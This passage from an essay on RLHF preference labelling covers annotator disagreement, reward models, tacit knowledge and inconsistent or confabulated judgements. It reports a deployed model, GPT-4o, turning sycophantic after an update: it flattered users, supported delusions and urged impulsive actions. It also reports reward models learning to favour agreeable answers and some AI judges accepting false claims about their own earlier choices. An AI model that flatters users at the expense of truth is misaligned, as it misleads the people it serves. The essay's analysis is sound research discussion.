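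A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores did slightly better. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.22 on diverging ones and 0.86 on agreed ties. The model responded a little to disagreement, but its gap still identified seriously divided pairs no better than guessing.

Part of the explanation may be that a pair counts as diverging only if at least one annotator had a significant preference, which is more likely when the two responses are very different. A reward model that has learned that long, structured answers are usually preferred will give the two responses in such a pair very different scores.

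Even when the gap between two responses' scores accurately reflects how annotators split, training can make the minority's favourite rare. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, training is meant to multiply the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If annotators split 60–40 in favour of A, the gap is 0.41, and with β at 0.1 the odds grow about 58-fold. An assistant that used to write A and B equally often would then write A 98 percent of the time.

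AI judges also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge named a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged, compared with 73.1 percent of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3 and 64.6 percent. Among the divisive requests they found in a public benchmark, six were ambiguous ones where a model had asked the user for clarification. The benchmark's judge marked that model as the loser in five of them.

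### Ratings, payments and averages

The simplest remedy is to collect more information from annotators than a choice and keep it through training. To test how much this changes the finished model, Ali and colleagues trained seven language models with DPO on people's ratings of how toxic responses were, varying the rating scale and how the ratings were combined. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' output for toxicity. The table shows the average change in toxicity score from before this training.

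| Choice | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but some of the differences they found probably come from the amount of data. The two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, and the unanimous version could use only about one response in seven. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, and majority voting did much worse. If one rater in three finds a response extremely toxic, that rating changes the average but usually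 not the majority vote.

Lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented dissenting raters any better. An average score can also hide dissent, since a 3 can come from three people who are unsure or from two who flatly disagree and one in the middle.

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure how strongly annotators preferred one response to another by asking how much they would pay to replace one with the other. Annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and it took them roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing between the responses. In one experiment, two assistants differed on just three requests, so annotators could also judge which assistant they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the payments picked the preferred assistant in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO.

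In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time. When the researchers weighted each pair by what people would pay, the payment method scored 56.7 percent and the other method 52.8 percent. This gain came from focusing training on what people said mattered. On matters of style, the payment method did worse, scoring 55.6 percent against 66.7 percent.

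The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each annotator's figures by that annotator's usual spread to make them comparable. This removes the difference between someone who cares a great deal about everything and someone who doesn't. A payment to replace B with A also measures only how much better A is than B, so it too leaves out any flaw they share.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

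A distributional reward model gives each response a range of likely scores, often described by a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They mixed the two sets of labels without marking which was which. The text accounted for a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated that the scores depended on something missing from the text.

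They then treated wide ranges as a warning, scoring each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range. They tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the better of two cautious versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

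Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on the full distribution of annotators' labels, including ties and strength of preference. Given one diverging and one agreed pair from MultiPref, their model identified the diverging one 61.5 percent of the time, and it predicted choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model. The original method scored 54.9 percent and was much less accurate at predicting choices. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 64.8 percent. All of these results are better than guessing, but the models still miss many divided pairs.

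A wide range of scores doesn't show who disagrees or why, and taste, ambiguity and carelessness can all widen it. Whoever trains the assistant must still reduce the range to one number. Using the bottom 1 percent favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes, which is sensible for dangerous requests but probably produces dull advice on a business plan.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added artificial votes to datasets that had only one label per pair. A Llama 3 model voted ten times on each pair, and the reward model was trained to produce a larger score gap when the votes were closer to unanimous. On 106 test pairs with several valid answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the estimated division of opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. Three annotators made those estimates by guessing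 how ten people would vote, so both the training and the test relied on guesses about the public.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. They compared two ways of using 50,000 annotations: one label on each of 50,000 pairs, or ten labels on each of 5,000. For a judge built on Gemma 2, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten, compared with 0.126 for the untrained judge's stated confidence. The result supports the statistical defence of simple labels, since labelling more pairs reduced the error more than labelling each pair repeatedly.

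The comparison between the two judges is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers also trained them differently. Simply rescaling the untrained judge's confidence reduced its error to 0.084. The labels also came from a Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas, so the study shows that a judge can learn the opinions of an artificial population. Even a perfect forecast of a 60–40 split would leave out the 1 unit gained and the 5 units lost.

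### A separate model for each group

Another approach keeps track of who gave each label. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating careless labels from real disagreement by estimating annotators' competence and systematic differences between groups. Models trained on the resulting labels did significantly better than models trained on labels combined in traditional ways. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built a model that learns how much each demographic characteristic matters. They found that ordinary language models failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, even when prompted to reason step by step.

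A model's behaviour depends partly on which group's ratings it was trained on. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. But people within each group agreed with one another only weakly, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure similar to kappa, so training a separate model for each group still averages over much disagreement.

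Separate models for individuals would avoid that, but they would require many more labels per person. They would still not measure how strongly someone prefers a response. If 60 percent of founders always choose A and 40 percent always choose B, the models for the two camps will assign equally high probabilities to their choices, even if one camp cares much more, because a Bradley-Terry score reflects only how consistently someone chooses. Individual labels, like pooled ones, also don't reveal a flaw that both responses share. The developer must still decide whose model to use when someone new submits a business plan.

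### Is one score enough?

Whitfill and Slocum think the field is right to want a single score for each response but collects the wrong data to measure it. They show that such scores can represent a developer's preferences between assistants exactly if those preferences are complete (of any two assistants, the developer prefers one or is indifferent), transitive, continuous, and independent of whatever two options have in common. If the preferences meet these conditions, the remedy is to measure the score properly.

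Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject completeness, the assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or values them equally. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Neither option may seem better, yet they aren't equal. If they were, adding a hundred dollars to one side would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A single score can't represent this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A tie button doesn't help, because annotators would use it for both "equally good" and "can't be compared".

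They suggest keeping the scores for different values separate for longer. For the business plan, response A might score 4 for warmth and 2 for accuracy, and response B the reverse. A second step weighs these scores against each other where it can, leaves some pairs unranked, and passes the result to a final decision. The weighing is visible, so critics can dispute it.

The same paper concedes that people need compact summaries of comparisons, such as reward functions, because a complete list would take up far too much space and give little guidance in new situations. It also accepts that treating qualities such as helpfulness as separate inputs to a single score has merit. Padmakumar and colleagues note that binary labels are cheap to collect and that training on them has been surprisingly effective.

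The assistant must send one response, so somebody has to make the trade-off between conflicting judgements. A single score seems adequate when one party is entitled to make that trade-off, such as a developer applying its own policy. It is a poor record of what a divided group thinks, because a formula that nobody chose for its fairness then determines the trade-off between the group's members.

Separate scores can also miss flaws, because someone has to choose the categories, such as warmth and accuracy, in advance. Ruth's sense that the praise in response A would suit any plan fits neither category, so even careful scoring could leave it out. An overall choice at least lets that impression count if it is strong enough to make her pick B.

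## Can people detect a flaw they cannot name?

Ruth's unease about response A is worth recording only if it reflects a real flaw. OpenAI faced a similar question in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of the company's expert testers said that the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their own interests.

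The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its updates on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

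The company then ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour on the new version, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests used to approve a release measured it either. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than its testers' subjective impressions when it made its decision.

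After its release, the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI itself listed fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the model's faults. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

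OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle changes. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over testers' impressions.

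Whether that criticism is right depends on how often testers also sense something wrong with updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI didn't publish that number. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw and testers sense something wrong with 80 percent of those. If they also sense something wrong with half of the good updates, an update that makes them uneasy has a 15 percent chance of having a serious flaw. If they sense something wrong with only one good update in twenty, the chance is 64 percent.

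The testers could have called the flaw sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the testers apparently didn't connect the word with what they felt. The case is decent evidence that people can notice a problem before they identify it, though we can learn little from it about flaws that have no name.

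### Knowing more than one can tell

Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave several everyday examples in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. Anyone can recognize a friend at a glance, yet almost any description of the friend would also fit millions of other people. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and they used even those pictures as only one clue among others. Polanyi later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

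He explains this by what we attend to. When we recognise a face, we attend to the person and rely on the eyes and mouth as clues. If we attend to the clues instead, we tend to lose our sense of the whole, just as a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times and listens to the sound. If he is right, making Ruth go through response A sentence by sentence might weaken the impression she is trying to explain.

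Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon began to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters could tell that this was knowledge because they had chosen which syllables came before a shock. Nobody deliberately put a hollow sentence in response A, so Ruth's inability to explain her reaction doesn't by itself show that she has detected anything.

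Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Polanyi accepted that studying a skilled person's movements can identify some of the acts involved, although a learner must still find the knack of combining them. Teachers convey what they can't put into words by pointing at examples, as a doctor does when teaching diagnosis at the bedside, and the student has to work out what the examples have in common. Similarly, annotators point at examples when they label preferences, and the reward model has to learn what the preferred responses have in common.

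In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins gave several reasons why knowledge goes unsaid. Sometimes nobody has made the effort to write it down, and sometimes it is a bodily skill, like balance. Collins used the term "collective tacit knowledge" for what a social group holds in common, such as its sense of what is fitting. People acquire this knowledge by taking part in the group. If Ruth's objection has simply never been written down, adding a sentence to the company's guidelines might be enough, but that could help much less if the objection depends on a shared sense of what good advice sounds like.

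### Measuring what stated criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the share of people's preferences that stated criteria do not capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements from mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were all made outside the study, for example by conference reviewers accepting papers, editors putting articles on a homepage, and readers upvoting stories. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and most of the rest come from totals such as like counts.

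The researchers turned this material into 42 prediction tasks, in which a model must tell the preferred texts from the others. They compared three ways of doing so:

- Programs check whatever a computer can establish by fixed steps, such as whether a change to some code passes its tests.
- Criteria in words join the programs. An AI judge scores each text on statements such as "no stumbles read aloud", and a second model learns how much weight each score deserves.
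- A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns directly from the texts and the judgements, with or without the criterion scores. Nobody tells it what to look for.

They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The articulability gap is the advantage of the model trained on the texts:

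gap = score of the text-trained model − score of the programs and criteria

share missed = gap / (score of the text-trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the text-trained model scored 0.792 and the criteria scored 0.665. Spangher and colleagues call the model's margin over 0.5, here 0.292, "shared preference", because a model can predict from the text only what readers' judgements have in common. The criteria scored 0.127 lower than the model, so they missed 43 percent of the shared preference (0.127 / 0.292).

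A gap like this would mean little if the researchers had overlooked good criteria. They drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used four automatic methods to find more. One shows an AI model texts with their labels, asks for criteria that would predict the labels, and then repeats the exercise with the texts that those criteria got wrong. To estimate what they had still not found, the researchers borrowed a technique that ecologists use for unseen species. If nearly everything in the latest catch is familiar, few species probably remain. In the simplest form:

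value of undiscovered criteria ≤ gain from the last round × m / (1 − m)

Here m is the share of the last round's proposals that nobody had proposed before. If the last round added 0.006 to the score and 40 percent of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than 0.004. This assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. For story upvotes, the score rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The search was less complete on five other tasks, including citations of academic papers, where further criteria could still have added more than 0.05.

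The text-trained model might also have relied on spurious cues, features that predict a judgement but are unrelated to quality. For example, a story may collect upvotes because its author posted it early, and its text may reveal that. The researchers looked for such cues by, for example, scrambling a text to see whether the model could still predict its success. They then removed the cue from the texts, compared only texts that matched on it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the scores.

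This mattered a good deal for stories, where the time and order of posting predicted upvotes better than the text did, with a score of 0.829. Allowing for 70 spurious cues lowered the text-trained model's score from 0.79 toward about 0.73. The 43 percent figure uses the uncorrected score. If the criteria stayed near their ceiling of 0.668, the correction would cut the gap roughly in half. Some gap still remained, including among stories posted at similar points in a thread.

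### Where the gaps are large

The gap could be calculated for 28 tasks. Creative writing and peer review had the largest, typically 34 to 39 percent of shared preference. These are some of the individual results:

| What the models predicted | Programs | With criteria in words | Trained on the texts | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
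| Acceptance of papers at an AI conference | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 39% |
| Whether maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Votes for answers to maths questions | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Whether an agency answers a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |

Criteria about shareability and misdirection predicted joke votes quite well, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs alone captured little. Maths and coding had substantial gaps in some tasks, even though developers often train models in these fields with automatic checks. People may vote for another answer even when a proof is correct.

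The texts that the criteria misjudged are often easy to appreciate. The text-trained model gave the BBC headline "Why is Archie not a prince?" an 86 percent chance of being among the most read, while the prediction based on the criteria was 10 percent. Two people who read 50 such texts per task pointed to clear writing, twists and novelty, but often struggled to describe these qualities further. The researchers turned 89 descriptions of what the criteria had missed into new measurements. Adding these narrowed the gap on only six of fifteen tasks, and never by more than 0.025.

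One possible reason is that whether a joke is stale depends on which other jokes people have heard, and an AI judge that reads one joke at a time has nothing to compare it with. When the researchers asked their judge whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, it answered yes for 99 percent of the jokes. Ruth's complaint about response A is similar. The response's praise would suit any plan, and she can sense that because she has read other plans and other praise. Naming the flaw wouldn't help a judge who had read only this response.

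But words may still capture what the criteria miss. In another test, an AI judge wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many upvotes it had received, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all 76,867 training examples, this model scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The short descriptions closed 77 percent of the gap between the criteria and the full stories. In a smaller trial, removing every evaluative word and rewriting the descriptions as flat plot summaries made almost no difference.

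Most of what readers responded to could thus be described in ordinary words. But nobody had managed to state the standard by which those facts made a story good, and the model still had to learn it from the votes. This is fairly encouraging for preference labels, because an annotator who can't explain a choice may still be responding to plain features of the text.

### Do bigger groups have more unspoken standards?

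If unstated preference comes from group norms, it should matter more when more people contribute to a judgement. Spangher and colleagues found some sign of this. Across the 28 tasks, the gap between what was predictable and what criteria captured had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of people behind each judgement. In academia, criteria captured 64 percent of what was predictable about prizes, 61 percent about acceptance and 58 percent about citations. An annual list of the best very short stories, chosen by editors, had no gap.

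The researchers take this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The support is modest, because the tasks with many judges are mostly crowd votes, while those with few are mostly decisions by editors and reviewers, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways. Upvotes and citations depend on who happened to see a text, and editors may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state. The researchers' analysis also left most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

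They cite some better evidence on group norms from outside their dataset. Food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. We would expect this result if people learn part of a standard from each other.

### What happens when criteria do the choosing?

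A difference in average scores might never affect a decision, so Spangher and colleagues also looked at cases in which the two models would choose different texts. In 523 sets of stories written to the same prompt, the text-trained model's top pick was one readers had favoured 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the criteria-based model's top pick and an expected 54 percent for a random pick. When only one model's pick was a favourite, the odds were about 1.5 to 1 that it was the text-trained model's. The corresponding odds for accepted answers to maths questions were 1.4 to 1.

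The odds were higher for academic papers, at 2.1 to 1 for acceptance and 4.4 to 1 for citations. These figures add less evidence than they seem to, because papers didn't come in natural sets. The researchers instead compared all possible pairs of preferred and other papers, which amounts to measuring the articulability gap again. Over all 16 tasks, the text-trained model chose better in 13, equally well in two, and worse in one, which involved captions for cartoons that neither model was shown.

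The researchers then asked whether selecting by stated criteria would push AI-written text away from unstated preferences. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They assembled 852 pools of stories, jokes and maths answers, mostly written by AI models but some by people. Each of the two models being compared ranked the items in every pool, and the researchers recorded where its top-ranked item placed in the other model's ranking.

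Their main text reports a clear asymmetry. The text-trained model's top-ranked text stood at about the 70th percentile under the criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked text stood at only about the 60th percentile under the text-trained model. The more detailed results in the appendix are much closer, at the 71st and 69th percentiles, and for maths answers the difference ran slightly the other way. No person judged the AI-written texts, and the researchers didn't train an assistant on either model's scores. The criteria also ranked a human-written story first far more often than the text-trained model did, 74 percent of the time against 55 percent in the larger story test. This experiment is weak support for the idea that rubrics drive out unspoken taste, though the idea is plausible.

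### From upvotes to preference labels

Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap one by one and were left with a pattern in people's judgements that their criteria didn't capture. They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. Better instructions for the AI judge raised the criteria's score by at most 0.05, and the gap was no larger for texts that could have been in the Llama model's original training data. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and every prediction from written criteria relied on an AI judge to apply them. When asked which papers would be highly cited, without any criteria, the judge scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria. It may have memorized some famous papers. It may also have used information that the criteria didn't draw on, in which case the gap is partly due to the list of criteria.

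The result may not apply to annotators, because readers who upvote a story have chosen to read it and often know the forum well, while annotators judge whatever pairs the company gives them. Spangher and colleagues expect people who know they are being observed to fall back on preferences they can state, so the gap could be smaller in paid preference labels than in upvotes. The closest evidence from requested judgements is the small study of business proposals by Lin and colleagues, in which adding the experts' written criteria usually made predictions of their scores worse. This is consistent with the experts using standards they did not state, but people can also invent reasons for a choice after making it.

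The gap also doesn't show that any individual sensed what the criteria missed, because a model can find a pattern in a million votes that no single voter was aware of. For most tasks the researchers had only totals, so they couldn't distinguish a shared but unstated standard from differences between readers.

Despite these doubts, a comparison can probably carry a signal that the annotator couldn't explain, and even a weak signal could matter. Suppose a vague unease cut a flattering response's lead over the alternative from 0.8 to 0.6. The chance of an annotator choosing the flattering response would fall from 69 to 65 percent. No single label would reveal the change, but the flattering response would win about 44 fewer of every thousand similar comparisons, and a reward model could learn from that.

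This works only if the unease changes some choices, and Ruth's didn't, because she followed the guidelines. People can also prefer the worse model. The users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the sycophantic model, so a reward model trained on their preferences would have learned to favour it. The training data had no way to record the testers' feeling that something was off.

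## Do labels and stated reasons reflect real judgements?

Ruth's unease about response A may not be a judgement of the response. Anyone who reads two long texts and then has to choose between them will feel something, and the feeling could come from tiredness, the previous pair or the question itself. If many labels begin this way, a reward model learns partly from answers that reflect no judgement, and a company that invited annotators to report vague unease would collect more such answers. The articulability gap, which researchers measured across many people's votes, doesn't rule this out.

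### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have also run into this problem. In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 would have done so by guessing. If everyone either had a fixed opinion or guessed, only 30 percent had a fixed opinion, since 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. Researchers call the guesses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because someone asked, without having a preference.

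Converse had good reason to suspect that people were guessing rather than changing their minds, because their first answers predicted their third answers as accurately as their second answers did. If their opinions had been drifting, the second answers should have been better predictors. Later analysts found a better fit with a model in which people have opinions but the questions measure them badly. Similarly, an annotator who gives two different answers may have no view, or may have one that the labelling screen captures poorly.

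People can also form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) illustrates this with an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent asked more for the riskier one.

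The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Sceptical economists repeated the experiment with real money and stronger incentives, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators rarely find out whether the response they preferred was better for the user.

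The gamblers who contradicted themselves felt about as strongly about their choices as those who didn't. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes an earlier experiment in which people graded the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. When people chose the safer bet, the average strength was 3.10 if they later priced the other bet higher and 3.06 if they didn't. An annotator who clicks "much better" may therefore have a preference that depends on the format of the question. Ruth might choose A in a direct comparison, where its warmth stands out beside B, but give B the higher score when she rates each response separately.

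### Asking the same annotator twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Few preference datasets contain repeated questions, so the researchers looked for near-repeats in two that do. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 150 requests, each rated for harm by 100 people. A language model scored how similar two requests were in meaning, out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called an annotator inconsistent on a pair if the annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 20 percent of 683 cases in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 cases in PluriHarms.

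Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one response more. The number of pairs is also uncertain, because a robustness check at the same threshold lists 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683 and puts the rate at 55 percent.

All 673 cases in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged four of those pairs to differ in substance. In one, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. A careful annotator could well find the second more harmful. The other three pairs are better evidence because the researchers considered them the same request in different words. In 17 percent of these cases, the ratings were still more than 30 points apart.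 One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a version about maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Even this rewording may have changed the substance, since annotators on average rated the first version 15 points higher. A reader who knows little about reactors could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more worrying.

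The strictest test used 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical response from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

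These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could think of any preference that would explain the scores. They found none for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. The 18 cases that involved opinions, values or a task are more relevant to Ruth, and the researchers classified 13 of them as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. If that pattern holds more widely, the main risk is that a label on a business plan reflects whatever the annotator happened to notice that day.

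### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests in PluriHarms. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the ratings came from a random selection of that annotator's answers

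A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. But the requests within a theme differ, and PluriHarms deliberately includes requests that range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can get a high ratio, while one who condemns every privacy request will get a low one. The measure may therefore count careful distinctions as inconsistency. This could also help explain why the more "consistent" half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness.

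The headline figure of 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of two smaller numbers in the appendix. The researchers simulated majority votes among five annotators and compared the results with votes drawn from all annotators. Drawing only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent. Drawing only from the inconsistent half, which nobody would do to improve a dataset, reversed 11 verdicts. Any random half would also reverse some verdicts, especially in a dataset built around borderline cases.

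Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the view that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. But carelessness could vary with content too, since people probably read greetings less closely than arguments. They also argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some, so one correction can't suit both. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in real training data, or whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

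An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared two AI responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent where they had first said "much better" and 59 percent where they had said "slightly better", but in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance. The overall rate is close to Converse's 13 in 20, though some of the changes may have been minor, because moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change.

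### Reasons for choices nobody made

Designers might ask annotators to explain their choices in order to separate real judgements from empty ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far such explanations can be trusted. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, they saw a new page with a single response, presented as the one they had chosen, and were asked why they had preferred it. Four of the ten pages showed the response they had rejected.

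Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 percent undetected, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87 percent of swaps. One of Wu's participants had chosen an explanation of how Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

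Language models sorted the 200 written reasons by the response they fitted:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Excluding objections and vague praise, 62 percent of the reasons still matched the original choice. Wu interprets this as a trace of memory in people who couldn't identify the swap. Some may instead have noticed and said nothing, because nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have written from memory without rereading the page. In each case, the original choice influenced what people wrote even though they hadn't objected. This gives some support to the idea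 that a judgement can affect behaviour without the person reporting it. It is weaker support for unnamed flaws, because these participants failed to report the swap but could put their reasons into words.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about labels than about explanations. Participants chose before the swap, and someone can choose a response for a good reason and then fail to notice that the next page shows a different one. Many of the pairs may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time. The page showed one response without its letter or the alternative, while professional annotation screens often keep both responses in view. Wu separately found that swapping a tenth of the labels barely changes a reward model's measured accuracy. Ordinary annotation screens don't secretly swap responses, although Wu treats undetected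 swaps as a source of corrupted training data. The narrower practical lesson is that a company that asks for reasons should keep both responses and the choice visible, and shouldn't treat a fluent reason as proof of a considered judgement.

### Would AI judges do better?

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges from eight companies. Each judge chose a response and explained why. The next message calmly stated that the judge had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. The judges had an advantage over the crowdworkers because their earlier answer was still in the conversation.

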